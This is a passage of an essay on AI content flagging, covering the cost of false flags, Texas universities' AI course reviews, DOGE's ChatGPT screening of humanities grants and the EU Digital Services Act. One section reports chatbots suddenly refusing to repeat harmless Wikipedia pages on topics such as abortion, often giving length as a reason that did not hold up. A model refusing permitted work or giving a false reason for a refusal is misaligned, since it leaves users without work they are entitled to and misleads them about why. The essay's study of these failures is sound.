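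Reviewers can let more errors through when disagreeing with the AI takes extra work. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), an experiment with 2,784 people, participants accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to correct the errors they found. A moderation tool that requires a written reason for removing a flag, but not for keeping it, could preserve false flags in the same way. Participants who were sceptical of AI also caught more errors than those who liked it.

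The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that over-reliance on automated advice varies with the task, the interface and who is accountable. It also cites research on aviation and monitoring in which people overlooked problems that an automated system had failed to flag. *Power Echoes* (2026) cites earlier research finding that heavy workloads impair moderators' attention and judgement. Low specificity creates more false flags, so it also tires the people who should remove them.

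A second opinion may help when the uncertainty is about the rule itself. *Venire* (2024) describes a system that uses moderation records to predict which cases moderators will disagree about, and sends those to a panel. Moderators who tried it resolved difficult cases more confidently. But each panel member adds reading time, so a platform can use panels for only a small share of posts.

### What the remedies cost

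Examples cost more to run than written rules because the model has to process them with every post. In the Bluesky study, they raised the cost of running Gemini 3.5 by a factor of 2.7 and GPT-5.6 by a factor of 32, and they made Gemma 4 more than six times slower. Majumdar and colleagues found no gain in the best F1 to justify this.

Much of the human work is unpaid. Commercial moderators or volunteers do most moderation, according to *MoMoE* (2025), so a detector that often flags acceptable posts may take up volunteers' free time. Student volunteers labelled the autism sentences in *AUTALIC*. Das and colleagues describe sending their contributors weekly prompts for a month but mention no payment.

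Those contributors had to look for remarks that hurt them and explain the hurt to strangers. Some people who joined the groups dropped out after the first weeks. The work is also ongoing, because insults change and each community needs its own examples. A company that uses such a collection saves money on moderation, so it has good reason to pay the people who made it.

Using the writer's identity has a different drawback. The equity-based ensemble runs its dialect model only on flagged tweets, which limits how many people it profiles, but it still produces a guess at the writer's race without their consent. Asking people instead pressures them to reveal their race or sexuality in return for fewer false flags. Those who stay silent for their own safety keep getting false flags, and a hostile outsider can lie about their identity.

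A platform could avoid some of this by attaching context to a discussion group rather than to individual users. The policy for a queer group could state that members use certain slurs among themselves, without the platform recording who the members are. An outsider who joined to insult people would get the same exemption, so members would still need a way to report abuse to moderators.

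## What is at stake when a flag blocks, ranks or reports speech?

A writer who is falsely flagged can lose a few seconds or most of a year's income, depending on what happens next. In a private writing tool, only the writer sees the flag, and they can ignore it. A social network can show a warning before someone posts, rank the post lower so that fewer people see it, or remove it. An employer or government that receives the flag can discipline the writer or withdraw their funding.

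Suppose that someone writes 200 harmless posts in a year and that a detector has a false positive rate of 5%. It flags about ten of them:

| What follows a flag | Cost to the writer over the year |
|---|---|
| Private suggestion | Ten warnings to read and dismiss |
| Prompt before posting | Ten interruptions, and perhaps a few harmless posts reworded or abandoned |
| Lower ranking | Ten posts that fewer people see, possibly without the writer knowing |
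| Removal | Ten lost posts, and perhaps a suspended account |
| Report to an employer or the state | Ten false accusations |

Many people would tolerate ten needless suggestions a year, but not ten false accusations. To keep the yearly chance of even one wrongful report below 1%, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.005%, or one harmless post in 20,000, which is a thousandth of the rate in the example.

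This calculation assumes that errors are random, but detectors repeatedly misread the same dialects and in-group words. Some writers would therefore get far more than ten false flags and others none.

The consequences can also change after people start using a tool. If an employer can read the log of a private writing assistant, a suggestion that an employee dismissed last year could become evidence in a disciplinary hearing.

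### What writers do with a warning

The best-known experiment on warnings is a randomised trial on Twitter, which Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico described in *Reconsidering Tweets* (2022). When a model flagged a draft as probably offensive, people in one group saw a message inviting them to reconsider. They could still send the tweet, edit it or delete it. The control group saw no message.

Those who saw the message sent 69% of the flagged drafts unchanged, revised 22% and abandoned 9%. Overall, they posted 6% fewer offensive tweets than the control group. Part of the drop came from tweets they wrote later, so the message seems to have had some lasting effect.

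The trial doesn't show that the revisions were improvements. Some people may have reworded or abandoned harmless drafts because of a false flag. Twitter acknowledged in 2021 that early versions of the prompt often flagged sarcasm and friendly banter as abuse, and it began to consider how often the writer and recipient talked to each other. A detector's output is also a poor measure of its effect, because a writer who swaps a flagged insult for one the detector doesn't recognise will seem politer.

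These were hostile replies, often written in anger. People writing a job advertisement usually don't mean to exclude anyone, so they may accept more of the suggestions, including the wrong ones.

### Course reviews at Texas universities

In autumn 2025, public universities in Texas began using AI to review how their courses present race and gender. The technique was much the same as in an inclusive-language checker, but the aim was nearly the opposite. Administrators wanted to find wording they thought promoted an ideology, and some of that wording was about inclusion.

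Texas State University's version is the closest to a writing tool. The Texas Tribune (2025), which obtained internal records, reported that administrators had flagged 280 courses and told lecturers to make the descriptions more neutral. Administrators supplied a prompt for an AI writing assistant to find language that signals "advocacy, prescriptive conclusions, affective outcomes or ideological commitments" and write three alternatives without it. They discouraged words such as "dismantling" and "decolonizing", and wanted titles like "Combating Racism in Healthcare" to become something like "Race and Public Health in America".

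INCLUSIFY, the German checker, also finds a phrase and offers alternatives, but its users can ignore them. Lecturers at Texas State, however, had until 10 December to finish their revisions. Aimee Villarreal, who leads the local chapter of a professors' association, said those who missed the deadline risked losing courses from the spring schedule. The university would not explain how it chose the 280 courses, so it is unclear whether AI played any part in the selection.

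The Texas A&M University System used OpenAI's services to build a tool for searching course descriptions and syllabi at its 12 universities. Korry Castillo, its chief strategy officer, tested the tool by asking how many courses at one university discussed feminism. She got a different number each time she reworded the question. A colleague replied that training could reduce the risk of inaccuracy but probably not eliminate it.

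Some variation is reasonable, because a course can mention feminism without being about it, but it means that the wording of a search determines which courses attract attention. The system did not give the Tribune its list of search terms. In one email, Castillo said she would share them with staff in person or by phone. The system's leaders promised "consistent, evidence-based criteria" and said that people would make all the decisions, but lecturers can't check whether criteria they haven't seen are consistent.

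A better model would fix only part of this. T. Philip Nichols, who studies educational technology at Baylor University, pointed out that a syllabus may not show how a lecturer handles a topic in class. For example, a reading list that includes a racist pamphlet doesn't show whether the class will admire or criticize it.

Texas Tech University provides the clearest account of what can follow a flag. Its chancellor, Brandon Creighton, had restricted teaching about race, sex, gender identity and sexual orientation, and in April 2026 he said that the university system had "built an AI algorithm" to help review courses. The university system released the results the next day, and The Texas Tribune (2026) reported them. Its universities had initially identified 1,403 courses. A committee of the governing board reviewed 92 of them and recommended changes to fewer than 60. Another 299, about five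 times as many as the committee wanted to change, had been "proactively modified" before they reached it.

The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that administrators gave departments written feedback from the committee in May. Alan Barenberg, a historian, said staff in his department were told an AI tool had produced it. The tool flagged readings from his graduate seminar on how historians have written about Europe, including a week on gender and sexuality. Barenberg said the feedback misdescribed at least one reading and seemed to include instructions for a different course. When he asked for clarification, he received a corrected form that still included an instruction to drop the readings. He said he was also told he couldn't appeal.

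This is one professor's account, and the published figures don't show how many of the committee's recommendations started with the tool. Texas Tech University's *Course Content Compliance* says the committee and the system's leaders evaluated syllabi, faculty comments and recommendations from university leaders.

Barenberg also ran a survey for the Faculty Senate, and 367 of about 2,150 faculty members responded. They reported changes, or requests for changes, in 277 courses because of the restrictions. About half said they had changed course content on their own, and roughly a quarter said someone at the university had asked them to. Barenberg acknowledges that the survey wasn't scientific, and people angry about the restrictions were probably more likely to respond. The senate had asked to email the survey to all faculty, but university officials refused.

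Faculty groups sued Texas Tech's chancellor and governing board in July over limits on teaching about race and gender. In *Texas Tech sued over limits on race, gender instruction*, Priest (2026) reports their argument that the limits suppress disfavoured viewpoints and leave professors unsure what they may teach. Their complaint alleges that the board barred professors from teaching Plato's *Republic*. A second lawsuit, over limits at Texas A&M, followed in August, as Priest (2026) reports in *Texas A&M sued over teaching limits on race, gender*. Both lawsuits challenge the limits themselves, so more accurate software would not resolve them. If a rule is unlawful, using a detector with higher recall would mean enforcing that rule against more people.

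### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

In April 2025, the United States government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that funds research in subjects such as history and philosophy. The grants were worth over $100 million. Grant holders and scholarly associations sued, and the ruling in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026) describes how officials chose which grants to cut.

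President Trump had ordered agencies to end programmes and grants for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). The review went through several steps:

1. The agency's own staff rated grants made since January 2021 as "high", "medium", "low" or "not applicable", according to how closely they related to DEI and other topics in the president's orders.
2. Two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body created that year, made their own selection. One of them, Justin Fox, had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "equality", "melting pot" and "gay". Fox sorted grants into lists called "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".
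3. Fox then gave ChatGPT the short descriptions of grants that staff had rated "not applicable". The prompt asked "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and required a yes or no with a brief explanation.

Fox didn't define DEI in the prompt, and testified to not knowing how ChatGPT understood it. Neither employee read the grant applications.

The third step could only add flags, because it was used to find grants that the agency's staff had passed. The words "at all" also favored a yes answer when the connection was weak.

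ChatGPT flagged a study of ancient texts attributed to Moses, on the grounds that they gave insight into Jewish thought, and a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes. The explanation for flagging the plastics history described the industry's influence on local officials and ended with "#DEI", but did not mention diversity or any group of people.

Other answers are harder to score. A study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs arguably relates to diversity because it concerns an ethnic and religious minority, but that doesn't make it the kind of diversity programme the president had ordered agencies to end. Without a definition of DEI, nobody can say how many of ChatGPT's flags were false.

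The losses were large for individuals. Katalin Balog, a philosopher, says she had to take leave from teaching as a condition of a $60,000 grant. The government cancelled the rest of the money three months into the grant year. Lee Jasperse, a literature scholar, had turned down other major work for a $30,000 fellowship and lost all of the money.

It is less clear how many of these losses ChatGPT caused. An agency official testified that the DOGE employees later wanted to end any grant that didn't fit the new administration's priorities, whether or not it concerned DEI. *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (Collins, 2026) reports that only about 40 grants from the previous administration survived. Officials would probably have ended many of the others regardless of ChatGPT's answers, and in those cases the flag gave them a written reason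 for doing so.

In May 2026, McMahon ruled that the cancellations had violated freedom of speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no authority to make them. The government had argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any sorting of grants by viewpoint. McMahon rejected this, calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". At least under this ruling, then, an official who acts on a flag is responsible for it.

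### When the rules change without notice

A writer may also get different verdicts on the same text in different months. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) tracked such changes in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, using 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social and political topics. About every two weeks, they asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chatbot to repeat each page and recorded refusals. They also ran the pages through OpenAI's moderation service every week.

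Between July and September 2025, average refusal rates ranged from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1. DeepSeek refused 31% of pages on topics heavily censored in China, compared with about 5% for GPT-4.1 and 0.4% for GPT-5.

Some refusal rates changed suddenly. In late August, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate for pages about abortion rose from 0% to 20%, in the same week that Texas legislators passed a bill against abortion medication. OpenAI had announced that GPT-5 would refuse less than its predecessor, but Dai and colleagues found no announcement about either topic. They say they can only speculate about the causes.

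These percentages are based on at most ten pages per topic, so the rise for Israel was no more than four pages, and the rise for abortion was two. Because models can answer the same request differently, Dai and colleagues ran some of the prompts another 100 times on GPT-4.1, whose abortion refusals had also risen. The model refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated page. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that page in earlier rounds. The researchers concluded that refusals about abortion had probably increased, though they had no similar set of 100 runs from before the rise.

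Refusing to repeat a page is also different from flagging it. Length was the stated reason for 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals, although the model repeated hundreds of pages longer than one it had refused for length. The moderation service, the only detector in the study, did not change between public updates. But its verdicts on 92 pages differed between dates, presumably because the researchers also had results from an older version. Four in five of its flags were for violence. One flagged page was about Joe Biden's family and mentioned the car crash that killed his first wife and daughter.

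The study is better evidence about prompted models than about dedicated moderation services. A newspaper that prompts a general model to screen comments could start rejecting remarks about abortion one week without changing its rules. A reader whose comment was rejected would not know whether the wording or the model was the cause.

Operators can reduce this risk by using a fixed model version where the vendor offers one. They can also keep a test set of harmless and non-inclusive passages and rerun each one several times whenever the vendor updates the model. If the updated model flags a harmless passage that the old one passed, they can investigate before writers complain.

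### Objections and replies

Critics fear that flagging will chill speech, with people avoiding lawful subjects because they can't predict what a detector will flag. The 299 courses modified before review at Texas Tech fit this description, although lecturers were also reacting to the chancellor's memos, which threatened discipline. The penalty probably influences people more than the flag itself, since ignoring the prompt in the Twitter trial carried no penalty and people sent more than two-thirds of the flagged drafts unchanged.

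If lecturers drop a reading before anyone reviews it, that decision won't appear in a count of removals or formal rulings, and the policy will look milder than it is.

**Uniform norms.** A popular moderation service can apply one company's judgement to thousands of sites, whereas a publisher's style guide affects only its own writers. Governments can then influence all those sites through the company. Chinese law requires AI-generated content to reflect "core socialist values", and in July 2025 the Trump administration said it would buy only "ideologically neutral" language models.

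Vendors still differ. The models Dai and colleagues tested refused largely different pages, so a site can compare services or write its own policy. That choice helps the site's owner, but writers benefit only if they can move to another site, which a university lecturer or an employee usually can't do.

Operators sometimes keep their rules private so that people can't evade them. This is a fair reason to hide how a platform detects organised spam or harassment, but a weak one for hiding the rules for describing a university course, because a lecturer who learns and follows them has done what the university asked. Publishing the rules also lets people point out when a detector has misapplied them.

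A written explanation for each flag doesn't solve the problem. Kath and colleagues describe platforms using language models to draft explanations for moderators' decisions. Such a draft may read well without stating the real reason for the decision, as the explanations for the humanities grants show.

If a writer can't appeal, nobody has to look again at a false flag. Barenberg couldn't challenge the decision itself, but his request for clarification did get some errors in his form corrected, which suggests that checking was worthwhile.

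Human reviewers make mistakes too, as defenders of these tools point out. The grant review had gone wrong before Fox opened ChatGPT, because people had chosen a keyword list containing "equality" and "gay", so removing the software would not have made the review fair. But human error is a reason to offer appeals whether or not software is used, and software increases the need for them because it can apply one bad instruction to a thousand documents in an afternoon.

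Some moderation also protects readers, and it can protect speech, because people who face constant abuse often stop posting. Dai and colleagues cite research that found Facebook's lack of moderation contributed to the genocide of the Rohingya in Myanmar, partly because the company devoted too few resources to languages with fewer users. These harms justify accepting some false flags when a detector looks for threats or harassment. They are a much weaker reason to flag "Latinx" or "decolonizing", because the likely harm to a reader is smaller and people disagree about the words.

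Students have interests too. Preston Parsons, who led a conservative student group at Texas Tech, said the limits on classroom discussion protected students and that professors could disagree outside class. A university may reasonably want its courses to match their descriptions, and it could check by asking the lecturer, who knows what the class covers.

Finally, defenders are right that advice isn't censorship when the writer can ignore it without consequence, as with Yoast's orange light beside "guru". A publisher that enforces its house style isn't censoring anybody either, since its writers can usually publish the same thoughts elsewhere. The defenders' argument fails when a deadline, a salary or a grant depends on accepting the suggestion, and it is weakest when the government sets the condition. McMahon accepted that a new administration may pursue its own lawful funding priorities,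 but not that it may suppress ideas it dislikes.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act, passed in 2022, gives people some protection against wrongful flags online. Under Article 17, when a service removes content, ranks it lower or suspends an account because it considers content illegal or against its rules, it must normally tell the user why. The service must identify the law or rule, say whether software detected the content or made the decision, and explain how to challenge the decision.

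Under Article 20, online platforms must let users complain free of charge for at least six months after a decision. They must not let software alone decide a complaint. Users can also take a dispute to an independent body, although its decision doesn't bind the platform. Small companies are exempt from the complaint rules.

Article 18 of the Act also requires a service to inform the authorities when it learns of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. Ordinary non-inclusive wording falls far below that standard, so the article does not require a service to report it.

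Article 15 requires services to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. The largest platforms must break these down by official EU language. The article doesn't specify which measure to use. Suppose that software removes 10,000 posts and 3,000 of the removals are wrong. If 5% of the people whose posts were wrongly removed appeal and win, the platform reverses 150 decisions. It could then report an error rate of 1.5%, although 30% of its removals were wrong.

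The platform would have to check a random sample of removals to find the higher figure, and even that wouldn't measure misses. The breakdown by language would have helped expose low recall like that found in Croatian comments. But the Act doesn't require separate figures for dialects or social groups, so a platform could report a low error rate for English while wrongly removing many harmless posts in African American English.

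The Act's protections apply to online services, so they don't cover a European lecturer whose university runs syllabuses through a detector, or an employee whose manager receives a writing tool's flags.
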